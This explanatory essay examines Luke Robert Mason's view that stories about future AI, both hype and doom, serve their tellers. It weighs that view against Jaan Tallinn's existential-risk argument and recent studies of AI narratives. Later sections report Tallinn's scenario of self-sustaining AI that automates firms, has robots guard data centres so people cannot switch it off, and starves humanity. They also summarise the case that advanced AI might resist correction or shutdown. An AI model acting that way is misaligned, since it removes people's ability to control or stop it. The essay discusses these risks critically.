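# Luke Robert Mason on AI risk, hype and who tells the stories about the future

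## Mason's work and the speakers he has hosted

Luke Robert Mason is a British futures theorist who directs Virtual Futures, a series of public events about technology and culture, and hosts the FUTURES Podcast. He treats both utopian and catastrophic claims about future AI as stories whose tellers have something to gain, and he wants audiences to ask who is telling the story and why. His main target is techno-futurism, the view, strong in Silicon Valley, that technology determines the course of history and will solve the main human problems. In response, he uses the plural "futures" to mean the many outcomes that remain possible, rather than one that a company or forecaster presents as inevitable.

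Mason came to the subject from the arts. According to the University of Warwick's *Luke Robert Mason*, he took a first degree there in theatre, performance and cultural studies and a master's in Birmingham in media arts philosophy. He has directed Virtual Futures since 2011 and hosted the podcast since 2019. In 2022 he joined Warwick's doctoral programme under two sociologists, Noortje Marres and Steve Fuller. His thesis is about legal personhood for robots, particularly how far the British public could help decide the matter. He planned an experiment using a robot to start discussion. His award covers a one-year master's and three years of doctoral work, which would take him to 2026. Warwick's undated profiles still list him as a student, so it is unclear whether he has finished.

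He also makes programmes for a living, so he works in the trade he criticises. His production company No Troublemakers Media's clients include MIT Technology Review and the American broadcaster PBS, according to *Luke Robert Mason* from the Institute of Unnecessary Research, an artists' collective to which he belongs. The same source mentions a web series for the technology site Futurism, in which he toured the United States visiting companies whose products once existed only in science fiction.

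Mason seems to have written no book or long essay on AI risk. The posts on his newsletter between January and May 2024 are podcast episodes and a notice of live events. His opinions have to be gathered from what he says in interviews with outlets such as Hyperscale and the Camdenist, in the introductions he reads on his own show, and in his questions to guests. The questions are the weakest evidence, because an interviewer may voice a view only to draw out a reply.

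### Virtual Futures

The original Virtual Futures conferences took place at the University of Warwick in 1994, 1995 and 1996, while the internet was reaching the general public. They combined philosophy and science with music, fiction and multimedia, and the Guardian called them the "Glastonbury of cyberculture", after the music festival. In a later account, Virtual Futures complains that people often portrayed the conferences as celebrations of technology and of a posthuman future in which machines remake or replace human beings. It says the mission behind the jargon and the techno parties was "rather more sober and more urgent". The organisers wanted to draw on several disciplines to find a new way to confront what technology was doing to the culture of rich countries.

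The organisation is writing its own history here, and in the same account it boasts of "renegade philosophers" and of wild predictions that were faithful to no academic discipline. Still, the sober version fits Mason's early work. Cybersalon's *Luke Robert Mason*, a short biography from a group that has sponsored his events, describes Virtual Futures as an attempt to look back critically at notions of "the future", and adds that Mason was curating an archive of mid-1990s cyberculture. A curator of old predictions sees many that failed, which may explain some of his wariness about new ones.

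Under Mason the organisation has mostly run salons, evenings with one author or a small panel. Virtual Futures' *Salons* lists them from 2012 to 2019, on subjects including sex robots, tear gas, bio-art, cryptocurrency and brain stimulation. Hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention, comes up repeatedly. One salon in 2016 was about whether anyone could meet the promise that virtual and augmented reality would be a $30 billion industry by 2020.

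The clearest case is a 2017 salon at which the media theorist Richard Barbrook talked to the writer and musician Pat Kane about the "Californian Ideology". Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined the phrase in a 1995 essay about writers and entrepreneurs on the American West Coast. It referred to their belief that computer networks and free markets would together set everyone free. Barbrook and Cameron saw this belief as a mix of hippie counterculture and business libertarianism. They complained that its believers presented a political programme as the natural course of technology, and forgot how much public money had gone into building computers and the internet. The ideology they described is recognisably an early form of techno-futurism.

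Mason himself interviewed Jaron Lanier the same year. Lanier coined the term "virtual reality", built some of the first avatars and went on to work at Microsoft Research, so he criticises the industry from inside it. Cybersalon's *Dawn of the New Everything with Jaron Lanier* advertised a conversation about "the broken promises of cyberspace", artificial intelligence and virtual reality. In 2018 the artist and writer James Bridle came to discuss *New Dark Age*, which argues that more data and more computing have left people less able to understand the world. Sally Davies, not Mason, conducted that interview, so although Virtual Futures thought the book worth an event, we can't infer from it what Mason thought of the argument.

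Virtual Futures also hosted enthusiasts. Aubrey de Grey, who says that the first people to live to 1,000 have already been born, spoke in 2017. His work on ageing is close to transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology. Virtual Futures wrote that de Grey "claims" to have a roadmap for defeating ageing, which stops short of endorsing him. It also invited Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, to talk about artificial intelligence, existential risk and the intelligence explosion. Mason's guests hold such different views that he could not agree with all of them, so inviting a speaker does not mean he shares their views.

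### Four terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Mason often adds that it would be conscious, which the usual definition does not require. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that happens when AI systems help build better systems, which are then better at AI research too. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

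People who fear an AI catastrophe often connect these ideas into a sequence in which AGI takes over AI research, progress becomes explosive, and humans lose control of the resulting superintelligence. The steps are separable, so someone can doubt that progress would be explosive and still worry about losing control of a very capable system that arrived slowly.

The word "permanent" in the last definition matters, and the historian Thomas Moynihan explained why on Mason's FUTURES Podcast, in the episode *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity. Survivors of the lesser disaster could continue human history, whereas extinction would take away the whole future as well as everyone alive. Researchers in this field therefore treat extinction as a separate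 category and not just as a very large disaster.

### Near-Future Fictions

Virtual Futures made its most direct reply to techno-futurism through short stories. In February 2017 it launched Near-Future Fictions, a series of evenings of readings, performance and live art, with the opening theme "Interrogating the Future". The announcement, The Kurzweil Library's *Near-Future Fictions Vol. 01* (2017), called for "an alternative discourse to the evangelisation of technology by the tech-elite". It appeared on the website of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting that humans will merge with machines and himself a clear example of the tech-elite.

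The announcement borrowed the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's maxim that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. A product launch shows people the product, but they can foresee the problems of mass use only by imagining millions of people using it at once, with all their other habits unchanged. Promoters have little reason to do that in public. Virtual Futures says later evenings applied the method to work, war, disease, decisions handed to algorithms, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

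None of this wording is signed by Mason. The 2017 announcement is signed "Event Producer", so the phrase about the tech-elite comes from the organisation he directs, though he seems unlikely to object to it.

### The FUTURES Podcast

Mason introduces the show by telling listeners that some of his guests' predictions will be preferable and others may seem impossible, "but none of them are inevitable". He has devoted plenty of time to catastrophe. In July 2020 he interviewed the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, before a live audience about threats to humanity's survival. The notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Martin Rees on the Futures Podcast with Luke Robert Masin* [sic] (2020), listed artificial intelligence among those threats and described both "alarmist rhetoric" and short-term thinking as obstacles to good planning.

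In 2024 he leaned towards inviting critics of the industry to the FUTURES Podcast. In April he recorded *Reclaiming Tech w/ Jeremy Gilbert, Alex Williams & Alison Winch* in front of an audience. The three cultural and political theorists discussed the power of Silicon Valley billionaires and how to rebuild digital platforms for democratic purposes. *Why Tech Needs Feminism w/ Dr. Eleanor Drage & Dr. Kerry McInerney* followed in May, and the two Cambridge researchers discussed, among other things, how language shapes people's idea of "good" technology. In July he recorded *Why Machines Can't Replace Us w/ Neil Lawrence*. Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former Amazon director, holds that if you set aside every human ability that a machine can take over, an indivisible human core remains. The episode also covered the hubris of trying to upload human consciousness. The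 podcast's website has summaries of these three conversations but no transcripts, so we can tell from them whom Mason invited but not what he asked.

Other episodes have fuller transcripts, and Mason's questions are most pointed in the FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*. He spoke with Ford, who writes books on automation, soon after Tesla announced a humanoid robot in August 2021. Mason kept returning to the promises made about AI. He asked which inflated expectations listeners should watch for, whether AI's history of boom and bust should serve as a warning, and whether the exponential growth in computing power predicted by Moore's Law was "just fiction". He also cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, calling it one of the "key promises" behind the excitement.

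Ford mostly agreed. He recalled that after Google publicised its first self-driving experiments in 2009, people in the car industry predicted that their children would never need a driving licence. But he did not expect funding and enthusiasm to fall as far as they had in earlier "AI winters", because Google, Amazon and Facebook had by then built their businesses around the technology.

Then Mason turned to Elon Musk, who had spent a decade warning about AI and was now promising humanoid robots. He wondered whether Musk's warnings were meant to plant the idea that AI is "far more imminent than it actually is". Mason reasoned that if you create panic about how advanced AI is going to be, the public will assume it is already that advanced, when on the ground "it's not there at all". He put this as a suspicion and offered no evidence about Musk's intentions. The remark also combines a guess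 about Musk's motive with a factual claim about the state of AI in 2021, and either could be right without the other. Ford thought Musk had been "over the top" but would not dismiss the danger. He said it would arise once machines could think at a human level and then go beyond it, and he put AGI at least decades away.

Mason spoke with Moynihan in early 2021, when Moynihan was working with the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford, and it closed in 2024. Mason said he liked to call researchers who study extinction the "no future folk", because they spend their lives mapping out what will eventually kill us. He also saw a "cruel joke" in rich technologists offering to repair a world that their own products had damaged.

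Behind the teasing was a worry about self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. Mason imagined a computer model that shows Miami under water in twenty years. People take the forecast for a fact, investors put their money into seawalls, and nobody works on stopping the flood. Moynihan agreed that this was a danger and called it moral hazard, meaning that people behave more recklessly once they have a remedy to fall back on. But he was not convinced that looking for remedies rules out acting responsibly. Another problem with the example is that a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, since a frightening enough model may persuade people to cut emissions. Mason had partly allowed for this a moment earlier, when he said that we need to predict risks to mitigate them.

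Mason raised the idea again with the architect and film-maker Liam Young in November 2024, in the FUTURES Podcast episode *Prototyping Near-Future Worlds w/ Liam Young*. He began by saying "The future is franchised", and explained that big-budget films shape how people picture the future and often drive the design of real inventions. He then asked whether we should be afraid that the futures we imagine will come true. These remarks come from an unedited, software-generated transcript (in which "BRIC economies" appears as "brick economies"), so his exact wording should be treated with some caution, but his general meaning is clear enough.

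Young said no. He argued that *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong, gives people a language for what is already happening, and that Orwell's *1984* was about 1948. But a few minutes later he gave a good example for Mason's side, the technology entrepreneur who reads Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* and decides to build its metaverse, having missed that the book was a warning. Mason then applied the argument to AI. He pointed out that programs that generate images and stories learn from past pictures of the future, so we now have to ask "what gets to create" these visions as well as who does. Young answered that AI is a mirror and that we need to fix ourselves.

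Mason made that recording at Dubai's Museum of the Future, in partnership with the Dubai Future Foundation. His test of asking who is telling the story and what they stand to gain applies to hosts like these as much as to Musk.

The FUTURES Podcast episode list then has nothing between February 2025 and February 2026, when Mason returned with an episode with the geneticist Adrian Woolfson on designing new species. In April he released *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2026), in which Fuller, his doctoral supervisor, talks about AI "unlocking undiscovered knowledge" in academic research. Two weeks later he released a conversation with the physicist Paul Davies about quantum mechanics, AI and consciousness. The descriptions of the 2026 episodes up to that point mention neither hype nor existential risk.

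## Mason's argument that stories about the future serve their tellers

Mason has made his case most fully in two interviews. The earlier one, on the London culture site Camdenist, is undated but probably appeared in summer 2021. It carries an advertisement for a philosophy festival at Kenwood House on 18 and 19 September, and The Festivals' *HowTheLightGetsIn Festival returns to Hampstead Heath in September 2021* gives the year. The later one, Hyperscale's *The Future of Humanity With Luke Robert Mason*, is a podcast conversation in Dubai with Briar Prestidge, whose company builds personal brands for executives. She released it on 14 March 2025, according to the episode list in *Hyperscale by Briar Prestidge*. They may have recorded it around 20 November 2024, when Mason was in Dubai interviewing forum speakers for the FUTURES Podcast. One of those speakers worked for the Earth Species Project,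 which uses AI to decode animal communication, and Mason also describes that project to Prestidge.

Mason doesn't set out the argument in order in either interview, but his points combine into one. When someone presents one future as inevitable, other people act on that story, and their actions can help to bring the future about. Frightening versions spread furthest through the media, and whoever told the story gains in the meantime.

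### One future or several

When the Camdenist asked Mason what the word "future" meant, he answered "Absolutely nothing." He objected to the word being singular. People who assume there is only one future can come to believe it is inevitable, whereas he thinks "everything is up for grabs".

Suppose a manager tells staff that automated call centres are the future. The staff will probably discuss how to retrain. They are less likely to ask whether the firm has to automate, or who decided that it should. If they consider several possible futures, they can see automation as a decision that somebody made and could have made differently.

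This argument is stronger against a salesman than against a careful forecaster. Someone who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date is not calling it inevitable. Mason rarely talks about probabilities, so it is hard to tell what he would think of such a forecast.

He also weakens his case by bringing in physics. He told the Camdenist that he found comfort in the block universe, the theory that past, present and future all exist equally, and he took it to mean that many versions of the future exist for us to step into. But the usual form of the theory has only one future, as fixed as the past, so he would need a theory in which time branches.

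### How a forecast changes the present

A forecast can have effects before anyone knows whether it was right. The Camdenist asked Mason if the future had become a commodity, and he said people use it as leverage: "It's personal, it's political, it's profitable." He gave the example of Elon Musk, who can raise Tesla's share price by talking about batteries on stage, or lower Bitcoin's value by tweeting about it.

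Tesla's share price depends partly on investors' expectations of future profits, so a promise about batteries can raise the company's value before it has built any. Tesla can then sell new shares at the higher price and spend the money on a battery factory, which makes the promise more likely to come true. An honest announcement of a better battery would also move the price, so the change in price shows that Musk can influence the market, but not whether he is right.

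Mason then said he feared self-fulfilling prophecies, and pointed out that rumours alone have caused banking crises. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only a little as cash, so if many customers withdraw at once, the last in the queue may get nothing. When a rumour spreads that the bank is failing, even customers who don't believe it join the queue because they worry that others will. The bank then has to sell its assets quickly and cheaply to pay everyone, and it can fail even if it was sound before the rumour.

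His other example was the shortage of toilet paper early in the Covid lockdowns, which he called "purely speculative fiction, on a mass scale". Shops stock enough for ordinary weekly needs, so when customers expect a shortage and buy two months' supply, the shelves empty. Other customers see the empty shelves and stockpile too. "Purely" is probably too strong, since people at home all day did need more toilet paper there, but fear of a shortage can cause one even when the factories are working normally.

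In both cases the outcome consists of what the believers do. A bank run, for example, is a lot of people withdrawing their money. Technology is different, because belief can attract funding for laboratories and computers but cannot guarantee that a design will work, so a prophecy about AI can only partly fulfil itself.

Mason gave Prestidge a more personal example. He has refused to take a genetic test because of the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. He imagined learning that he had an 80 per cent chance of a heart attack by the age of 35, and worrying so much that the stress caused one. That could happen, but a patient with such a result could also see a cardiologist. Mason leaves this out, though he had partly allowed for it when he talked to Moynihan.

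The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has since made a similar but more developed argument in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. In The Maybe's podcast interview *Beware the AI Prophets*, she calls prediction "a command disguised as a description". She argues that facts belong to the past and present, so a prediction is at best an educated guess, and people usually make one because they want something. Someone who tells you it will rain in a couple of hours may be telling you not to go for a walk. The programme's notes give the example of an executive who says AI will be doing your job next year. If enough employers believe this, they buy the product and reorganise their companies around it, and the prediction comes true.

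Véliz explains better than Mason does how a forecast can work as an instruction. Her example shows the idea's limit, since a forecaster who wants you to stay indoors can still be right about the rain. According to her publisher's summary, Swift Press' *Prophecy* (2026), predictions about humans "tend to be self-fulfilling", which leaves room for exceptions. Forecasts don't affect the rain but can help cause a bank run, and their effect on a new technology falls somewhere in between.

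### Frightening stories and the people who build AI

Mason thinks the media favour some futures over others. "Dystopia does very well," he told Prestidge. People hear about the future on their phones, he argued, so stories that can't be told quickly don't reach them. He said cheerfully that Prestidge cuts her podcast into short videos to "propagandize" the futures she wants. She added that fear brings clicks and clicks bring revenue, which supports his explanation.

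His main example was *Black Mirror*. Mason noticed that people now call odd things they see in the street "a bit Black Mirror", using a fictional future to describe the present. Liam Young made a similar point on Mason's podcast when defending the series. Mason also blamed the media for making young people anxious by constantly telling them there may be no future, particularly because of climate change. He offered no figures on anxiety and didn't try to separate the effect of the stories from that of climate change itself.

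Prestidge then said, "AI is going to kill us all." Mason agreed that this was another of the stories and said there were "political reasons for why people drive those narratives". She asked if the fear was supposed to make people pause and try less. He said no. In his view, the people who say that AI will make humans obsolete, and that AGI will soon be as good as we are, are the people building the AI. They want the public to believe that "we're nearly there" so that their present work looks more advanced than it is. He thought AGI was a long way off and didn't expect it within ten years.

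Mason doesn't explain how a company would profit from saying AGI is close, but his Tesla example suggests a way. A company that sells a useful chatbot is worth roughly what the chatbot can earn. If investors think the same company is about to build a machine that can do most people's jobs, they may pay more for its stock because they expect it to earn some of what those workers are now paid. So the company gains if investors think AGI is close, whether or not it is.

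Executives' large promises are easy to find. *Work in the Future* (2026), published in *SFRA Review*, a journal about science fiction, reports that Musk expects his humanoid robots to work everywhere in society and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers to describe the AI revolution as a renaissance. Altman's version is much more cheerful than the story of obsolescence that Mason attributes to the builders, but it would serve the same purpose, because in both the product is about to change everything.

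Mason's argument has a gap here, because he says that stories about AI killing us have political motives but then gives a motive for a different story, that AI will replace us. It is obvious why a company would say that its product will soon do everyone's work, but less obvious why it would say that the product may kill people. Mason had suggested a reason in 2021, when he wondered aloud to Martin Ford whether panic about AI makes people think it is more advanced than it is, but he doesn't make that connection for Prestidge.

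He doesn't answer the technical case for existential risk either. Its proponents argue that an AI system much more capable than its makers might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Mason doesn't say which part of this argument he rejects, and it isn't obvious that a speaker's motive could settle whether it is right.

His remarks about the media also suggest a rival explanation, which he doesn't consider. If stories spread because they are short and frightening, the story of AI killing everyone could become popular without any company promoting it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need evidence of what the companies did.

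The idea of self-fulfilling prophecy also raises a difficulty for Mason's claim about the builders. If talk of AGI attracts money, and the money pays for more researchers and computers, then the talk probably brings AGI closer. That is a reason to take the forecasts more seriously, even if the people making them are self-interested. Mason could reply that money can't buy whatever is missing, and his doubts about whether anyone understands consciousness suggest that he would.

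### Behind the scenes with Sophia and Nigel Ackland

Mason is more convincing when he discusses a particular machine. Prestidge had spent time with Sophia, a humanoid robot that gives interviews, and they had matching lightning-bolt tattoos. She told him she couldn't help feeling Sophia was almost real. Mason was interested in that feeling, but said Sophia was "a character". Behind the robot, one cable runs to a plug and another to a computer, where someone often sits programming the robot. He asked whether Sophia was funny, or whether the humour came from the people who designed her.

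He had just raised a similar question about his host, Prestidge. She had arrived in a flowing silver dress, and a team behind the cameras helped to produce the person her followers see. He asked whether she would recognise herself in a chatbot trained on all her videos.

Mason's question is a good one, but the comparison only partly supports his argument. Prestidge has a team and is obviously a person, so having a team doesn't by itself show that there is nobody behind the performance. When Mason described the people behind Sophia, Prestidge replied that robots can learn, much as people learn from their parents and friends, and Mason moved on without answering. He does establish the narrower but useful point that people who watch Sophia on a screen may credit the robot with work that humans are doing off camera.

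Mason's other example is the late Nigel Ackland, who lost an arm in an accident and became the "pioneering pilot" of the bebionic, an advanced artificial arm. Ackland used to show it at Mason's salons, where people asked how they could get one. Mason and his colleagues called this "prosthetic envy", and Mason chaired a salon on it in May 2016. The event page, Virtual Futures' *Prosthetic Envy* (2016), defined the term as a claimed willingness to swap a healthy limb for a bionic one, and called for scepticism about such "prosthetic promises".

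Mason told Hyperscale that Ackland gave a different account in the bar afterwards. Ackland could spin his wrist all the way round, so he felt enhanced in a way, but "what I feel more than anything else is different". The arm was heavy and hung from a suction sock over sharp bone and soft skin. It rubbed and made him sweat, and by the end of the day it hurt. He also told Mason that wiping yourself with a bionic hand is dangerous.

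*Prosthetic Envy*, an essay by Ward, O'Hara and Mason that grew out of the salon, adds that Ackland's bionic fingers came off while he was walking a dog. Another panellist, Cathrine Disney, who was born with a limb difference, wore no artificial arm because she was more dexterous without one. Ward, O'Hara and Mason concluded that people who envied these devices were unknowingly wishing for a lower quality of life. They also objected to stories that turn disabled people into a "prototype" for the future human, arguing that what matters is whether a device improves its user's life. The singer Viktoria Modesta, who performs in elaborate artificial legs, had evidently felt the pressure of being that prototype. Before Mason interviewed her at the Victoria and Albert Museum, she texted to ask if he minded her not wearing one of them.

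Ackland spoke more kindly of the arm elsewhere. Danaylov (2013), in *Nigel Ackland*, quotes him comparing it to "being human again". "Not particularly functional, but the psychological benefit is immense!" he said. He valued being able to shake hands. We might apply Mason's own test and note Ackland's connection with the manufacturer, but the two accounts don't really conflict, since the arm hurt and he was also glad to have it. Ward and colleagues included some of that gladness in their essay, but Mason left it out when he told the story in Dubai.

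This example depends little on anyone's motive. Mason learned that the audience was wrong about the arm by talking to the man who wore it. When he says that AI companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI, he gives Prestidge a reason they might exaggerate but no comparable evidence about their systems.

### Escaping death and starting again

Mason has known transhumanists since he was eighteen, when he met Max More, a leading advocate of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. He says he loves More dearly, but he told the Camdenist that many people are fascinated by the future as "escapism from mortality", because people in the West have not learned to accept death. He added that some of the people he would least like to spend time with want to live the longest.

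The same article has a joke about annoying transhumanists by telling them you want to die at sixty-nine, as David Bowie did. The wording leaves unclear whether Mason or his supervisor, Steve Fuller, made the joke, which would suit either of them. Fuller recommended a "death based approach to life" in the FUTURES Podcast episode *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*.

People who fear death may still be right that science can delay it. On mind uploading, Mason discusses both people's motives and whether it would work. He told Prestidge, who wants to upload herself, that nobody knows whether it is possible, and then raised some practical objections. One, from a story by the neuroscientist David Eagleman, was that doctors would have to copy the brain while the patient was alive, so society would first have to accept a form of euthanasia. If the customer's virtual world were sealed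 to stop other people meddling with it, nobody outside could check that the process had worked. Another objection, from the computer scientist Edward A. Lee, was that running a copy of a small, efficient brain might take many racks of servers. Mason said that in an energy crisis, "uploaded Briar Prestidge" might be the first thing switched off.

Mason is much warmer about people who experiment on their own bodies and report the results honestly. When Prestidge admitted that the microchip in her hand had moved an inch towards her arm, he praised her for sharing it. Mason himself had declined a chip at a party in Texas where everyone had been drinking. He also likes More's idea of morphological freedom, which would let people choose different kinds of bodies without all chasing the same improvements.

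Mason has comforting ideas of his own. He told the Camdenist that perhaps nothing simply ends, that we may all contribute to a collective consciousness, and that some dreams may foresee the future. The evidence for these ideas is no better than the evidence for uploading, and they also make death easier to face. Anyone who suspects the transhumanists' story because it is comforting has the same reason to suspect Mason's.

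He sees something similar in the appeal of catastrophe. He said humanity has a "weird self-esteem crisis" and is so down on itself that an apocalypse has become almost attractive, as a chance to start again with a new "operating system for society". He called this "the easy way out" and said we should do the hard work here and now. This is a fair criticism of people who half hope for a collapse, but it doesn't apply to those who worry about extinction and want to prevent it, because extinction would leave nobody to start again.

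### Keeping several futures open

Mason's remedy is to keep several futures in mind and to start from the present. He told Prestidge that it is sometimes more interesting to ask what concerns us today, and how those concerns might carry forward, than to transport people to 2050. He credited the novelist William Gibson with saying that we see the future only in the rear-view mirror, an image that people usually attribute to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. He also draws on Eagleman's "possibilianism", which means staying open to many explanations until there is evidence to choose between them.

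Véliz reaches a similar conclusion. Her publisher says a free society needs "not more prediction, but better preparation". But preparation takes money and time, and we can't prepare equally for everything. A government deciding how much to spend on flood walls, vaccines or AI safety has to judge which dangers are more likely and which would be worse. Mason's openness would stop it from ignoring a possibility too early, but he says little about how to choose after that.

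Mason is also unclear about how much we should imagine. "If you can imagine it, it can occur," he told the Camdenist. He found this liberating, but he also warned people to be careful which futures they pictured because they might get them. Yet he later told Prestidge that we need to play with the future. If imagining a disaster helps to cause it, playing with dark futures is reckless, and the readings he put on at Near-Future Fictions would be dangerous too.

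He could avoid the problem by separating imagination from belief. The shoppers emptied the shelves because they all believed there would be a shortage. Someone who reads five stories about five different shortages has less reason to rush to the shops. On this view, the harm comes from persuading people that one outcome is certain, and imagining several outcomes protects against it. Mason doesn't draw this distinction in either interview, and sometimes he seems to reject it, as when he tells the Camdenist that "thoughts can be causative". The distinction wouldn't be a complete defence anyway, because the entrepreneur who read *Snow Crash* and set out to build its metaverse only had to think it was a good idea, not that it was inevitable.

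## Does a speaker's motive count against a warning about AI?

On 5 July 2017 Mason interviewed Jaan Tallinn in London about existential risk and the intelligence explosion. Tallinn, the Skype engineer, gives money to organisations that study such risks. He had also been an investor in the AI company DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the event page, Virtual Futures' *Intelligence Explosion* (2017). The event was supported by PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI and that produced the $15.7 trillion forecast Mason later raised with Martin Ford. Tallinn and PwC were among those who stood to gain from talk of powerful AI that night.

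Virtual Futures seems to have published no recording, so we don't know whether Mason asked Tallinn about any of this. But the evening illustrates a wider dispute. People who share Mason's suspicion think that interests shape the talk about AI risk, and that this talk then narrows what governments consider. Their opponents reply that who makes an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound.

### Tallinn's case

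In late April 2026, Tallinn explained his fears at length to the physicist Steve Hsu in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold. He most fears what he calls self-sustaining AI, which could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help.

He argued that people can still switch AI off because it can't yet build and maintain the things it runs on. But companies have a reason to replace workers whenever machines are faster or cheaper. He suggested imagining an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, and then carries on developing AI with nobody there. If robots also build and guard the data centres, people can no longer easily switch the AI off. He compared this to Covid, which is still around despite people's efforts to stop it.

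In one version, the economy gradually turns to serving AIs, data centres outbid farms for land, and people starve. Tallinn thought this was probably not very likely, because it has too many steps, but he offered it as an easy one to follow.

The argument could hold even if no machine were conscious or hated anyone, but it requires AI to become good enough at physical work as well as programming, and governments to let the process run. Tallinn doesn't treat either condition as certain. He pointed out that companies could have made money from human cloning but mostly haven't, and that people worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

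Like Mason, he also worries about creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, so he avoids giving a probability of catastrophe. When pressed, he guessed that humanity would be about 80 per cent doomed if he gave up the work and spent his time on his hobby, dancing.

Tallinn has interests on both sides. He led the first funding round of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Hsu put Tallinn's stake at about $10 billion, but Hsu got that figure by asking an AI, and Tallinn didn't confirm it. Tallinn refused a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation he co-founded. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He gets richer if Anthropic grows, and the slowdown he wants might make him poorer. He has also spent seventeen years and a lot of money on the idea that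 AI is dangerous, and it would be embarrassing for him if that idea turned out to be wrong.

### How much a motive should matter

Suppose a fifth of the old houses in a town need a new roof. You know nothing else about yours, so you put the chance that it needs one at 20 per cent. A roofer who earns commission looks at it and says you need a new roof. He says this to 90 per cent of the people who need one and 80 per cent of those who don't.

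Of 100 such houses, 20 have bad roofs, and he condemns 18 of them. He also condemns 64 of the 80 good roofs. Only 18 of the 82 roofs he condemns are bad, so his verdict raises the chance that your roof is bad from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Now suppose a surveyor with nothing to sell gives the same verdict. She condemns 80 per cent of bad roofs and 20 per cent of good ones, which comes to sixteen of each, so a roof she condemns has a 50 per cent chance of being bad.

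In general, you multiply your starting odds by the chance that the speaker would say this if it were true, divided by the chance that they would say it if it were false. Your starting odds were 1 to 4. Hearing it from the roofer multiplies them by 90/80, which hardly changes them, and hearing it from the surveyor multiplies them by 80/20, which makes them even.

Because the roofer earns a commission, his warning is very weak evidence that your roof is bad, but it still makes that slightly more likely. Concluding that the roof must be fine because he wants the work is a mistake logicians call a circumstantial ad hominem, an attempt to refute a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation. The roofer's word is more useful when it goes against his interest. If he says your roof is fine, the chance that it is bad falls from 20 per cent to 11.

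He can also take you up the ladder and show you the hole. His commission then matters much less, because you can see for yourself. Tallinn's argument about the plug is similar, since anyone can ask whether AI could come to maintain its own power supply and chip factories. But outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model or read a laboratory's internal test results. Most people have to rely on testimony for claims about those, so Mason is right to ask what the speaker gains from making them.

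### Research on AI narratives

Two recent papers examine the stories themselves. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. Another was by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI already does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked of each text what future it describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change.

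Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR are all deterministic. MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance if markets are left alone, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen. All three treat the outcome as nearly fixed unless people adopt their own remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows policy to a few extreme choices. Their objection is close to Mason's complaint about a single future, and it applies to the industry's critics as well as its promoters.

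"Deterministic" seems too strong a word for a conditional warning, though. A doctor who tells you you'll die without an operation is trying to change the outcome. The sample is also small, with one text for each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they can't say how such ideas reach policymakers. They see traces of the ideas in laws and strategies from several countries, but they haven't shown that the manifestos influenced those documents.

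Oldenburg and Papyshev's alternative is for governments to try policies on a small scale, watch what happens and revise them. This would work well for biased hiring software but badly for a disaster that nobody survives, because there would be no chance to revise anything. They reply to this objection that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but they leave open whether that will remain true of more powerful systems, which people who worry about extinction would call the central question.

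Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) took a larger sample. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers defined AI by its contest with human beings, and that a considerable proportion relied on machines becoming conscious or sentient without explaining how that would happen. The papers often calculated probabilities, and one gave a 5 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within a few years. The researchers think that such figures make speculation seem precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than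 to plausible dangers that policymakers should put first.

Bareis and colleagues give readers a checklist that includes a version of Mason's question, whether authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Their review reports the authors' disciplines, mostly computer science and engineering, but not how many had money at stake. Bareis and colleagues also say that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their own value. That may well be true, but a survey of academic papers doesn't test it.

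Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which their sample also excludes. Two of their main criticisms don't apply to Tallinn's version of the argument, because it doesn't depend on consciousness and is largely about infrastructure and economic pressure. He told Hsu, for example, that the war in Iran was slowing AI down by disrupting energy supplies and plans for data centres in the Middle East.

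Sorting people by their supposed interests can also go wrong. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped make the existential-risk agenda central to American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev use him as a representative of the people who reject that agenda, and they quote enough of his manifesto to show that he does reject it. He and MIRI both think AI will be enormously powerful, but they want opposite things from the government.

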